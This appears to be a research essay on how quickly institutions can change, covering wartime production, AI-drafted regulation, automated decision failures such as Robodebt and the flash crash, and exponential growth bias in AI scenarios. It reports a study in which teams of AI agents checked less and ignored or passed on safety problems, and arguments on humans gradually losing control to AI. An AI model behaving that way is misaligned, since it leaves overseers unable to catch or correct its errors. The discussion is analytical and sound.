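German reunification took 328 days from the opening of the Berlin Wall. In that time the two governments merged their currencies, negotiated a treaty of union, and settled the country's borders and alliances with the four powers that had occupied it in 1945. They saved a great deal of time by using an existing article of the West German constitution that allowed new states to join, so nobody had to write a new constitution. East Germany adopted most West German law on a single day.

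### What made speed possible

Agreement on one goal was probably the main reason institutions moved quickly. Before Pearl Harbor, car executives insisted that only a small part of their equipment could make weapons. Afterwards, their companies converted nearly all of it. The machines had hardly changed, but the government had banned car production and the public supported the war.

The US government took on financial risks that would normally have made manufacturers cautious. It paid for 89% of the $3.84 billion invested in aircraft plants between 1940 and 1945, so manufacturers risked little if the orders stopped. Warp Speed took on the same kind of risk for vaccine makers. The government also set aside slow procedures. In July 1940 Congress let the army negotiate contracts instead of taking competitive bids, and in 2020 American regulators authorised the vaccines under emergency powers,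 months before full approval.

Most of these efforts also started from an existing design. Field notes that engineers had finished designing every widely used American warplane before the country entered the war, and that all but four had flown by then. The Liberty ship came from a British design of 1879. The atomic bomb is the exception. It had no existing design, so the government paid for several approaches at once.

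Idle capacity explains much of the wartime growth. In 1940 more than 8 million Americans, 14.6% of the labour force, were unemployed, and by 1944 the rate had fallen to 1.2%. Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, estimates that factory output from a given amount of labour and equipment fell by 3.7% a year between 1941 and 1944. The economist Robert Gordon disputes this and thinks the war made industry permanently more productive. But the shortages, hoarding and repeated stoppages that Field describes make a fall plausible. If Field is right, the economy grew by putting more people and machines to work, and it could not keep growing that way once they were all in use.

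### What speed cost

Moving fast wasted a lot of work. One new aircraft plant in New Orleans cost more than $23 million and produced two planes. Designs changed faster than factories could adjust their assembly lines, so thousands of new bombers flew straight from the factory to modification centres, where workers tore out equipment and replaced it. Regulators also made mistakes in 2020. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, for COVID patients in March. It withdrew the authorisation eleven weeks later because the drug probably didn't work.

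Governments also forced people to take part. The United States conscripted about 10 million men, rationed food and petrol, and gave some families near the Manhattan Project's sites only weeks to leave their homes. In 1942 it removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast, most of them American citizens, and held them in camps. By the Independent Institute's figures, 405,399 members of the American forces died in the war and 670,846 were wounded. The average work week in manufacturing rose from about 41 hours in 1941 to 45 in 1944. People accepted these demands partly because they expected them to end.

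### Did laws, beliefs and families keep up?

Some laws changed as fast as production did. The number of Americans who had to pay federal income tax rose from 4 million in 1939 to 43 million in 1945, and the government began taking the tax out of wages. That change lasted, while rationing and most price controls ended soon after the war.

Beliefs are harder to judge because behaviour can change without them. BLS (1944), a report by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, shows that the number of women making aircraft, engines and propellers rose from 23,000 in January 1942 to almost 500,000. Across the economy, 36% of women worked outside the home in 1944. By 1947 the share had fallen to about a quarter, roughly its 1940 level. Some women left by choice and others lost their jobs to returning soldiers, so the reversal doesn't show what they believed, but it does show that a large change in daily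 life can fail to outlast the emergency. Racial segregation in the armed forces outlasted the war. President Truman ordered an end to it in 1948, and the army took several more years to comply.

Families sometimes changed very quickly, though nobody had planned it. The American divorce rate more than doubled between 1940 and 1946. In eastern Germany, births fell from about 1.6 children per woman in 1989 to about 0.8 in 1994, as people put off having children while their jobs and institutions disappeared. This drop was as sharp as the changes in most factories. Opinions about the role of the state changed much more slowly, as the earlier evidence on East Germans showed.

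### Are these speeds an upper bound?

If willing people with unlimited money could go no faster than this, a writer might reasonably treat wartime speed as the limit for any society. Field gives this view some support, because he doubts that the United States could have mobilised sooner than it did in 1942 and 1943.

Wartime economic growth fell just short of the rates that some forecasters expect from AI. Output grew 18.9% in 1942, the best single year. Over the three years from 1941 to 1943, it multiplied by 1.64, compared with 1.73 at 20% a year and 2.2 at 30%. Growth then slowed sharply, whereas explosive growth would have to continue after the idle workers had found jobs.

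Even these figures make the war economy look stronger than it was. Field explains that government statisticians lacked good data on weapons prices and assumed they had stayed flat. The B-29 bomber cost about three times as much as the older B-24. If part of that difference was inflation rather than a better aircraft, output grew less than the official figures show. Defence also grew partly at the expense of the rest of the economy. FRED's figures imply that in 1942 defence added 29 percentage points to growth while everything else subtracted more than 10. Consumers suffered less than this suggests. *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization* (Rockoff, 2025) finds that their inflation-adjusted spending was higher in every year of the war than in 1940, although new cars were almost impossible to buy.

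The fastest case on record isn't an upper limit. The economy of Guyana, a country of fewer than a million people, has grown by more than 30% a year in several of the years since 2020 because foreign companies began pumping oil off its coast. The whole world can't copy Guyana, but its example shows that output can grow this fast while courts and elections move at their usual pace.

People could also have avoided some delays in these emergencies without any new technology. The aircraft contracts stalled for a summer over profits, and the atomic programme waited two years for a decision. In 2020 some scientists proposed deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers, which might have produced results sooner, but regulators kept to ordinary trials. People in these cases also had no AI to draft contracts, plan production or spot errors. How much such help would speed up a decision depends on how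 much of the decision people would hand over to AI.

These efforts also had narrow aims, which makes them weaker evidence that society can change quickly. Officials could count bombers, doses and signatures on a treaty, and they knew when they had finished. An AI transition would require decisions about work, income, education and political power at once, and people disagree about what a good outcome would be. The United States spent the summer of 1940 arguing over who should bear the risk and who should profit, and a government with far better tools than Roosevelt had could still spend years on the same argument.

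## Could governments and firms decide at machine speed by delegating to AI?

Better tools can shorten the work that goes into a decision, such as research and writing, but they do much less to settle an argument over who should pay. How much AI could speed up government therefore depends on how much of a decision consists of such work, and on how much people delegate to AI systems that act without waiting for a person each time.

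### One safety rule, step by step

In November 2021 Congress told the US Department of Transportation to require automatic emergency braking, in which a car detects an imminent collision and brakes by itself. The department's road safety agency, NHTSA, describes most of what followed in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024).

| Step | Time taken | What AI could shorten | What would still take time |
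|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining and vote in Congress | 5 months | Drafting, estimating effects | Reaching a majority |
| Evidence and first draft | 19 months | Analysis, cost estimates, writing | Crash-avoidance tests with real cars |
| Consultation and final rule | 11 months | Sorting comments, drafting replies | 60 days for the public to comment |
| Requests to reconsider | 6½ months | Drafting replies | 45 days to file a request |
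| Implementation | 5 years 4 months from the final rule | Software and design work | Retooling factories, road testing |
| Appeal | In court since January 2025 | Legal research, briefs | Judges' and governments' decisions |

The last three steps overlap. Carmakers originally had until September 2029 to comply, nearly eight years after the law passed. If AI had cut the first draft from 19 months to one, and officials had issued the final rule the day after the comment period closed, the wait would have been 27 months shorter. That is less than a third of the total, because most of the wait is time for carmakers to prepare. AI might shorten that preparation too, by helping engineers improve the braking systems.

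The time for objections was useful because it let carmakers get NHTSA to correct a pedestrian test that was stricter than the agency had intended for very narrow vehicles. AI might have caught that mistake in minutes. But the carmakers also asked that drivers be able to switch the system off, and that cars pass even if they touched the test target at low speed. NHTSA refused both requests, and these disagreements were mostly about cost and acceptable risk. A shorter deadline would also shut some people out, as the company Autotalks missed even the 45-day limit.

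The appeal has been slow for reasons unrelated to legal research. Carmakers sued on 17 January 2025, and the new Trump administration froze pending regulations three days later (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). The government then asked the court to pause the case, and the carmakers didn't object. In November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to 2031. Its head said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected" (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

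Two years earlier, NHTSA had pointed to rapid progress. In one test at 70 km/h, the share of vehicles that avoided the target every time had risen from 10% to 56% in one model year, though the rule requires success at up to 100 km/h. The agency had estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year. If that is right, and carmakers do no more than the law requires, a two-year delay could lead to about 700 more deaths.

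Other American rules have taken even longer to write. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) finds that workplace safety standards issued between 1981 and 2010 took more than seven years on average, and ranged from 15 months to 19 years. Experts and officials blamed added procedures, changing priorities and strict review by judges. AI could help most with the procedures. However, GAO told Congress that some people defend the slowness as deliberate, because it lets officials weigh workers' protection against employers' costs.

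### AI that drafts rules

In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the department responsible for the braking rule planned to use Google's Gemini to write rules much faster. The department's top lawyer, Gregory Zerzan, told staff that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that a rule should be ready for White House review within 30 days. "We want good enough," he said. At a demonstration, Gemini produced a document that looked like a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that it lacked the legal text. The department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was still unpublished.

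The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, promised similar savings when it offered the US housing department a tool to find and delete regulations. In *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), DOGE estimated that lawyers would need 1.2 hours for each section of regulation instead of 30, though neither figure was measured. In FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*, a former Labor Department official called DOGE's assumptions about how long people take to review public comments "wildly incorrect", since the work often took weeks even on rushed rules.

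DOGE promised that staff would make all the decisions, but its instructions made deletion the default. An employee had to write three or four sentences of explanation to keep a section that the AI had marked for deletion, but only about one sentence to delete a section that the AI had marked to keep. An employee who agreed with the AI could just select "agree". With hundreds of sections to review, a tired employee could let the AI decide most of them, even though no one had formally delegated those decisions.

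The tool reviewed more than a thousand of the housing department's regulatory sections, and according to Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA*, it reportedly wrote all the deregulations at the consumer finance bureau. FedScoop's source couldn't tell whether any housing rule had changed as a result. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) describes a Treasury tool that also picks out regulations to rescind and drafts the documents. But agencies don't disclose which rules they wrote with AI, as the law professor Bridget Dooling points out in an abstract included in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't compare those rules with others for speed or quality.

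The United Arab Emirates announced a more ambitious plan in April 2025. Akin Gump's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* (2025) describes a database that would combine laws with court judgments and data on public services, so that AI could track the laws' effects and suggest changes. The government expected to issue legislation up to 70% faster, according to Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law Isn’t Necessarily a Terrible Idea*. The government's later white paper, which Pinsent Masons summarises, ranks coherence and clarity above "faster law" and keeps people in charge of oversight.

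Sorting public comments is the step with the best evidence of time saved. In 2025 the British government reported that its tool Consult had sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, and that experts had spent 22 hours checking the results. American agencies are trying similar tools, and the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already uses one. It also reports warnings from former officials that courts could overturn the resulting rules. If an agency then had to start again, it could easily lose more time than it had saved.

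### Albania's AI minister

Albania went furthest in its announcements. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama named an AI system called Diella as a minister and said it would gradually take over decisions on public contracts, to make them free of corruption. Fourteen months later the government was only just ready to start building the new procurement system. In a speech published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said that Diella "is being prepared" to help at every stage, from technical specifications to the evaluation of bids. The agency's summary adds that humans will still make the decisions. In the agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, the economy minister gives next autumn as the target for using AI in procurement.

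Diella could still save businesses a lot of time, because it is meant to collect their documents from more than 40 public registers. But an AI system doesn't remove corruption if people can corrupt its instructions or data. According to 24 Orë's *“Diella”, ministrja virtuale kundër korrupsionit*, the reporting network OCCRP found that the agency that created Diella was under investigation over rigged tenders.

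### Agents that negotiate

Firms have delegated bargaining to AI, though mostly over small deals. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Van Hoek et al., 2022) describes a trial in which Walmart let a chatbot negotiate with 89 suppliers within limits set by its managers. The chatbot reached agreement with 64% of them, in 11 days on average, and saved Walmart 1.5%. Walmart gained mainly by negotiating with suppliers that its buyers had been too busy to deal with. A program can reply in seconds, so the suppliers probably accounted for most of the 11 days. If they also used agents, the negotiations could finish in minutes.

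Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, proposes something similar for citizens in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025). The economist Ronald Coase argued that people could settle many conflicts by bargaining if bargaining cost nothing. For example, a builder who wants to work at night could pay the neighbours for their lost sleep, but negotiating with 300 households would cost more than the extra hours are worth. If an AI agent negotiated for each household, the builder might reach a deal in an afternoon. Someone would still have to decide whether the builder has a right to make noise or the neighbours have a right to quiet, because that determines who pays whom. Poorer neighbours might also accept less money for the same lost sleep.

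In the closest experiments, AI has helped draft compromises, but people have still judged for themselves whether to agree. Tessler and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, had an AI system write statements on divisive questions that small groups in Britain could support. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time.

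| Case | Promised | Measured by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US transportation department | Draft in 20 minutes, ready for review in 30 days | None reported |
| DOGE's tool | 1.2 hours of lawyers' time per section instead of 30 | None reported |
| United Arab Emirates | Legislation up to 70% faster | None reported |
| Albania | AI takes over decisions on public contracts | Decisions still human |
| British consultation tool | 75,000 days of officials' work saved a year | 50,000 responses sorted in 2 hours, plus 22 hours of checks |
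| Walmart's chatbot | Agreement with 20% of suppliers | 64%, in 11 days on average |

### The flash crash

Financial markets delegated decisions to computers long before any of these trials. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several percent within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. US regulators reported in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* that an investment company had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the stock market, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

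That rule created a feedback loop. High-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to each other. This raised trading volume, which made the program sell faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, although an earlier sale of the same size had taken more than five hours. In one 14-second period, the high-speed firms traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Each program was following its instructions, and no person could have understood what was happening in time to intervene. American prosecutors later said that a London trader who placed fake orders had contributed to the crash.

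The fall stopped after the exchange's software halted trading in the contracts for five seconds. The pause gave buyers' programs time to return but was far too short for people to confer. Regulators then added longer pauses to give people time to respond. Under current rules, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index stops trading in all American shares for 15 minutes, and an extreme move in a single share stops trading in that share for at least five minutes. One exchange, IEX, delays every order by 350 millionths of a second to reduce the advantage of the fastest traders.

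Trading pauses can also make a sell-off worse. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7% fall. Investors rushed to sell before the markets closed, which triggered the closure sooner, and regulators suspended the rule within a week.

Trading shows that an industry can hand millions of decisions to machines and still keep the power to stop them. But trading mistakes are unusually easy to reverse. After the flash crash, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, some at a penny a share. A government that wrongly cuts off someone's income can repay the money later, but by then the person may have lost their home.

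### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran nationally from 2016 to 2019, automated the search for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. It took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. The scheme counted 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, so she seemed to have claimed too much while unemployed. She then had to find old payslips to prove she owed nothing.

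Officials had sometimes averaged income before, but staff had checked the cases. Automation raised the number of notices from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. By the time a court approved a settlement in 2021, the government had admitted that it had no legal basis for claiming debts of about 1.8 billion Australian dollars from more than 400,000 people. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

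Robodebt used simple arithmetic, and a capable AI system might have noticed the mistake, but officials went ahead even though government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. The scheme made claims within weeks, while its victims needed more than three years to get it stopped. Any government that speeds up its decisions without speeding up appeals risks a similar delay in stopping a harmful scheme.

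Using several AI agents to check each other may not solve this. In *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026), Srinivasan and colleagues studied why teams of agents can act less safely than a single agent. On software and consulting tasks, much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem for someone else. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Group chats and mutual criticism didn't reliably help, but appointing one agent as safety lead or having a coordinator publish a safety specification did. The workplaces were simulated, so the size of the problem in a real ministry is unknown.

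### Does competition force people to delegate?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of companies and governments without any AI system seizing it. Suppose two firms bid for the same contracts, and one requires a manager to approve every offer. Once its rival's AI can make equally good offers in seconds, the firm that waits for approval loses business until it drops that requirement or goes bankrupt. Governments might face the same pressure from rival states. Managers and officials could end up as figureheads, as they do in *AI 2027*.

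Human approval becomes impractical at high volume. If an AI system makes 10,000 decisions a day and each takes ten minutes to check, an agency needs about 208 people working eight-hour days to check them all. It could have two people check a random hundred instead. But if one decision in a thousand is wrong, the system makes ten mistakes a day, and the two checkers have less than a 10% chance of finding any that day. Sampling is much better at finding errors that affect a large share of cases, as Robodebt's did, but it helps only if somebody acts on the findings.

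Competition puts less pressure on governments to delegate when no rival can make the decision first. No other agency can issue America's braking rules, and a citizen can't get a state pension from a faster government. The people affected by these decisions also need to accept the decider's right to make them. The couple whose benefits are cut can vote out a minister, or at least make her explain herself in parliament. If she says only that the AI decided, they have lost that control, even if the decision was correct.

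Liability also gives firms a reason to limit delegation. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A few hundred dollars won't deter an airline, but a firm whose AI agent could sign a ruinous contract has good reason to restrict what the agent may sign. Insurers may insist on such limits. Liability slows delegation less as AI makes fewer mistakes, because expected damages eventually fall below the savings from delegating.

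Governments can also forbid delegation, which removes the competitive pressure to delegate if the ban covers every competitor. German law allows a fully automated administrative decision only if legislation permits it and the decision involves no discretion. Skerry (2026), writing for the campaign group Public Citizen, wants the US government to keep AI out of rulemaking. Bans are hardest to maintain between rival states, which can't easily check how each other's decisions are made. But the American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement isn't binding, but it shows that rivals don't always want the fastest possible decision.

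Some decisions also come too early to delegate. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that people will face certain problems before AI is capable and trustworthy enough to solve them. Agreements to share power are one example, since countries may be willing to sign only while nobody knows who will be ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want governments to remove rules that make it needlessly hard for officials to use advanced AI. These positions are compatible, because officials could use AI for research and drafting while people still make the final decision.

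### Choosing to wait

People could also slow the technology to give institutions more time. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November, Amodei made a more detailed proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He opposes a general pause but wants outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.

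A fixed wait matters more once everything else gets faster, as with the waiting time in a research project. If a company needs nine months to build each generation of models, a three-month wait slows it by a quarter. If AI cuts the building time to one month, the same wait makes each generation take four times as long. A company with a 90-day wait could complete at most about four generations a year, or six with a 60-day wait. Progress could still be very fast, as with Ord's three-month minimum.

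The public comment period for the braking rule was also sixty days, and NHTSA needed another nine months to respond and finish the rule. Officials judging a new AI model would have to work far faster, probably with AI's help, and would need the authority to reject it after the review. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would let leading companies shape the rules to suit themselves. That is a reason to have someone other than the companies decide when a wait should end, but it doesn't show that waiting is a mistake.

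Getting everyone to wait is the harder problem. If only American companies waited, developers elsewhere could use the time to catch up, which is why the July letter called for an international effort. Stock exchanges avoid this problem because a market-wide halt stops every trader at once.

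## Does exponential growth bias explain why imagined futures change slowly?

Governments can deliberately slow AI down, and courts or mines can delay its effects even if nobody wants that. A writer can also make an imagined society change slowly by mistake. The proposed explanation for this mistake is that writers neglect compounding, so they assume social change is linear even though the technology behind it grows exponentially.

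Suppose a novelist believes that AI has taken over the work of 1% of employees and that this share doubles every year. In the first year it rises by one percentage point, to 2%. If she keeps adding one point a year, she'll imagine 8% of employees affected after seven years, but doubling would have reached all of them during the seventh year. The parliament in her novel would stay calm because she had greatly underestimated how many employees were affected.

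This counts as exponential growth bias only if she accepts the growth rate and thinks parliament would respond to the lost jobs. If she expects the doubling to stop at 10%, or thinks politicians would ignore even mass unemployment, the calm parliament she imagines follows from her beliefs.

No published experiment seems to have tested this explanation on stories or scenarios. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) calls for more behavioural experiments on technologies that don't exist yet, but such experiments usually measure how people respond to a future that researchers have described, not how they write one. The nearest evidence is the COVID study by Lammers and colleagues, in which people who worked in short steps reached higher estimates, and these statistically accounted for their extra support for social distancing (p = 0.011). Misjudging a number may therefore affect what people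 think society should do. However, the exercise could also have raised the estimates and the support separately, for example by making people think about the epidemic for longer.

### From a laboratory question to a written society

Experimenters usually give people a growth rate and ask for the result. A fiction writer chooses both, and she may start with the result. Suppose she wants her characters to be ten times richer after ten years. If she ignores compounding, she'll choose growth of 90% a year, because adding 90% of their starting wealth each year would make them ten times richer in ten years. The correct rate is about 26%, and compounding at 90% would make them more than 600 times richer. Her society would still look as she intended, and the bias would appear only in the growth rate, which would be much too high.

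Authors also often decide when something happens, whereas most experiments ask how large something will be. This makes a big difference to the bias. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele asked another 232 students how long 974 cases would take to reach a million. A student who treated growth of 26% a day as linear would have answered nearly eleven years. The median answer was 30 days, which is correct, both among students told the growth rate and among those told the doubling time. Still, 42% of those told the growth rate and 21% of those told the doubling time expected the disease to spread too slowly. But a scenario writer who asks when AI will have taken over half of all office work may be much less biased than one who asks how much it will have taken over by 2040.

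Unlike the students, an author can calculate, show drafts to friends and revise for months. This helps with imagining future robots or incomes, but much less with marriage or manners, because the author has no number to start from.

Some customs can be measured numerically. *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* (Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson, 2022) forecasts Americans' moral opinions up to 2030, on the theory that an opinion spreads if widely accepted kinds of argument support it better than its opposite. But the share of people who hold an opinion can't grow by a constant percentage for long. Someone who underestimates how fast such an opinion will spread may have misjudged the arguments for it without making any mistake about compounding.

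People seem to underestimate rapid social change, even in retrospect. *The accuracy of gist* (Vartanova, Eriksson and Strimling, 2025) reanalysed three American studies in which 2,236 participants estimated how public opinion had changed over several decades. Among those who thought a given opinion had shifted, 70% on average got the direction right, and their collective estimates tracked the real changes well. However, they underestimated the fastest changes, such as the rise in support for same-sex marriage. An author with the same tendency would imagine futures in which customs change too slowly. But exponential growth bias need not be the cause, because people who are unsure tend to give moderate answers, which are too low for the largest changes even when growth isn't exponential.

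People can also underestimate change because they believe something is stable. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* reports that laypeople consistently underestimate how much personality traits change, but make this mistake much less often about health or leisure. The same people answered both kinds of question, so a general difficulty with estimating growth is an unlikely explanation. An author might similarly believe that family life is stable and medicine isn't.

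Some predictions made at the start of the pandemic overestimated social change. Hutcherson, Sharpinskyi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Accuracy, Media Representation, and Public Perception of Psychological Scientists’ Judgments*, asked 717 scientists, most of them psychologists, to predict how American society would change. After six months, the scientists had been right about the direction of change 50.5% of the time, about the same as chance. They correctly predicted more depression and political polarisation and less trust, but overestimated the size of all three changes. Laypeople were no better at predicting the direction. Six months is too short for compounding to matter much, so these results don't rule out exponential growth bias over decades, but they are evidence against the idea that people always imagine society staying the same during dramatic events.

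### Checking the explanation against the essays and scenarios

An author who underestimates compound growth should imagine slow change in every field. In his 2024 essay, Amodei imagines medicine advancing enormously faster while much of ordinary life stays recognisable. His medical forecast hardly requires an understanding of compounding, because a hundred years of ordinary progress in ten is a constant tenfold speed-up, which someone who thinks in straight lines could imagine as a steeper line. But the bias still can't explain why he would draw a steeper line for medicine than for politics. Amodei explains much of that difference himself by asking what limits each field.

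Authors may calculate compound growth correctly where they have figures and rely on intuition elsewhere, which is a narrower and more plausible version of the explanation. In *A History of the Future*, the number of robots grows faster than exponentially while American elections stay on schedule. But L Rudolf L gives reasons for many of the delays in social change, so the contrast isn't good evidence of a mistake.

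The error should also grow with the length of the forecast, so a biased author's society should look about right at first and then fall further behind. Altman's essay comes closest to this pattern, since it spreads a new social contract over "a few decades" while allowing for a decade of research in a year. Amodei expects most limits on AI to loosen with time, and people in *A History of the Future* have lost control of nearly all important decisions by 2040. These societies depart further from the present as time passes, as an author who believed in temporary bottlenecks would expect.

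Working in short steps should reduce the bias. *AI 2027* is consistent with this, since it proceeds month by month for much of its length and has some of the fastest political change of any of these works. But an author who already expects events to move quickly has more reason to write month by month, so the expected speed may explain the format. Steps can also slow a story down, as the yearly timelines in the Future of Life Institute's contest may have done. And steps help an author less when nothing in the timeline doubles than they helped participants in the COVID study, where each step matched one doubling.

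Finally, the bias should be weaker in people who work with growth rates every day. Meikle gives an example of experts who planned for compounding. In 1990, biochemists set out to transcribe the human genome within 15 years, although they had managed only one ten-thousandth of it in the previous year. At that pace, the work would have taken ten thousand years. If their output had doubled every year, they would have finished in the thirteenth year, which is when they did finish.

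Economists also calculate compound growth professionally, so if the bias were the main cause of slow imagined societies, economists should imagine some of the fastest ones. Many expect slow change instead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* finds that economists expect AI in 2030 to be far more capable than today's, but GDP and employment to stay close to their historical trends. They give exceptionally rapid AI progress a 14% chance. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a similar group of "economic skeptics", who disagree about when AGI will arrive but expect it to transform the economy in the 2040s or later. Economists may be wrong, and experience with growth doesn't remove the bias completely, but their views are more likely to come from beliefs about how economies work than from misjudging exponential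 growth.

*Taking AGI Literally* (Cunningham, 2026) suggests another possibility, that people may not think to do the calculation. Cunningham knew how to do it, but he had worked on the economics of AI for two years before he really asked himself what the world would be like if computers could do everything people can.

Having done so, he found a place where neglect of compounding could hide inside a reasonable argument. People often object that AI will take 20 years to spread through the economy. Cunningham supposes that AI doubles potential output every year, and that actual output catches up so slowly that closing half of any gap would take 20 years. Write *g* for the continuous growth rate of potential output and *λ* for the rate at which the gap closes. Actual output then settles at

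*λ* / (*λ* + *g*)

of its potential. Here *g* is ln 2 and *λ* is ln 2 / 20, so the fraction is 1/21. That sounds like a severe delay, but potential output was only 1/21 of its current level about 4.4 years ago. The economy would be 2.3 times its original size after five years and 49 times after ten, and would then keep doubling almost every year.

The result depends on what "20 years" means. If every advance took exactly 20 years to have any effect, the economy would show no effect for the first 20 years. An author who has good evidence for gradual adoption but imagines a complete delay instead would depict a society that changes far too slowly. She would sincerely believe in bottlenecks, and be partly right, but she would still have neglected compounding.

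### Other explanations

The pace of change in each of the works can be explained without exponential growth bias, although the bias is most plausible in Altman's essay. A reasoned belief in bottlenecks is a better explanation for Amodei and L Rudolf L, who both name many of the steps they expect to be slow. In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, L Rudolf L also argues that AI that replaces human labour would make existing powers more effective and more entrenched, so the old hierarchies that survive in his scenario reflect a prediction he has defended elsewhere. One could test whether an author relies on a bottleneck by asking her to rewrite the society without it, since politics that stayed just as slow would have to have another cause.

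Authors can also assume without noticing that institutions will stay the same. *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* accuses economists of changing the numbers in their models while assuming that property rights and human preferences will work as they do now. If an analysis rests on ten independent assumptions, each with a 60% chance of being right, all ten are right only 0.6% of the time. Real assumptions probably aren't independent, but the paper's criticism doesn't depend on the figure. An economist can calculate exponential growth correctly and still assume that people will own the machines, so listing the hidden assumptions would help more than correcting the arithmetic.

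If wishful thinking shapes imagined futures, welcome changes should arrive sooner in them than unwelcome ones. Meikle's experiments on motivated reasoning give this explanation some support, and he also cites a Gallup survey in which most Americans expected AI to improve lives and eliminate jobs, but not their own. Amodei imagines democracy reviving within a decade, which fits this pattern. His later essay doesn't, because it predicts rapid job losses. *AI 2027* fits even less well, since almost everyone dies in one of its endings.

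An author may also keep society familiar for the audience's sake, as Clark may have done in his story about the sleeping daughter. If the need for recognisable characters explains this, an author's stories should generally show less change than the same author's forecasts. Academics face similar pressure. An economist commenting on *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* writes that reviewers hate unfamiliar setups, and that small changes to established models are much easier to publish.

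Some authors want to influence how people feel or vote. Issues in Science and Technology's *Step Into the Free and Infinite Laboratory of the Mind* argues that *Star Trek* was meant to change how audiences felt about the future, not to give them a detailed road map. *A collective blueprint, not a crystal ball* (2021) notes that companies and campaign groups publish energy scenarios to move policy and opinion in their favour. An author who wants to reassure the public will probably describe slower change in public than in private. Altman's early expectation that AI would quickly upend the software industry was bolder than his public essay of 2025, but he may have changed his mind in between. Plans or forecasts he wrote privately in the same month as the essay would be much better evidence.

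### An experiment with writers

Researchers could test the proposed explanation directly by randomly assigning about 300 writers to three groups and asking them all to imagine the same economy 20 years from now.

- The growth-rate group learns that output grows by 19% a year.
- The doubling-time group learns that output doubles every four years, which is almost exactly the same rate.
- The intermediate-dates group learns the growth rate, then writes a few sentences about society after 4, 8, 12 and 16 years before describing year 20.

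Output ends up about 32 times larger in every group, while linear growth would make it only 4.8 times larger. Each writer describes an ordinary day in year 20 and that day's main news in 500 words. The researchers then remove any growth figures from the passages. Raters who don't know which group each writer was in read the passages in pairs and choose the society that has changed more, judging work, government, family life and medicine separately. Because raters compare pairs, the researchers don't have to invent a unit for measuring changes in customs.

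After writing, everyone estimates how much larger the economy has become. The researchers then tell a random half of each group the correct figure and let all the writers revise. This step matters because the groups' first drafts could also differ for other reasons. "Doubles every four years" may simply sound more dramatic than "grows by 19%", and the third group spends longer on the task. If writers imagined too little social change because they neglected compounding, those who learn the figure should change their societies more than those who revise without it.

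To test the other explanations, the researchers would also ask the writers for a plain list of predictions and the reasons for any delays. They would tell half the writers that their readers are anxious members of the public and the other half that their readers are government planners.

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Exponential growth bias | Doubling times and intermediate dates raise both the estimates and the amount of social change, and writers speed society up when they learn the correct figure |
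| Belief in bottlenecks | Estimates rise but society stays slow, and writers speed it up only when told that the delays they named have gone |
| Wishful thinking | In every group, changes that the writer would welcome arrive sooner than changes the writer would dislike |
| Recognisable characters | The stories show less change than the same writers' lists of predictions |
| Wish to reassure | Writers addressing the anxious public describe less change than writers addressing planners |

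More than one of these explanations could be true, and the size of each effect would show how much each explanation mattered. If exponential growth bias is a cause, doubling times should change how the stories portray medicine as well as government. If they changed only the portrayal of government, that would support the narrower idea that writers neglect compounding where they have no figures.

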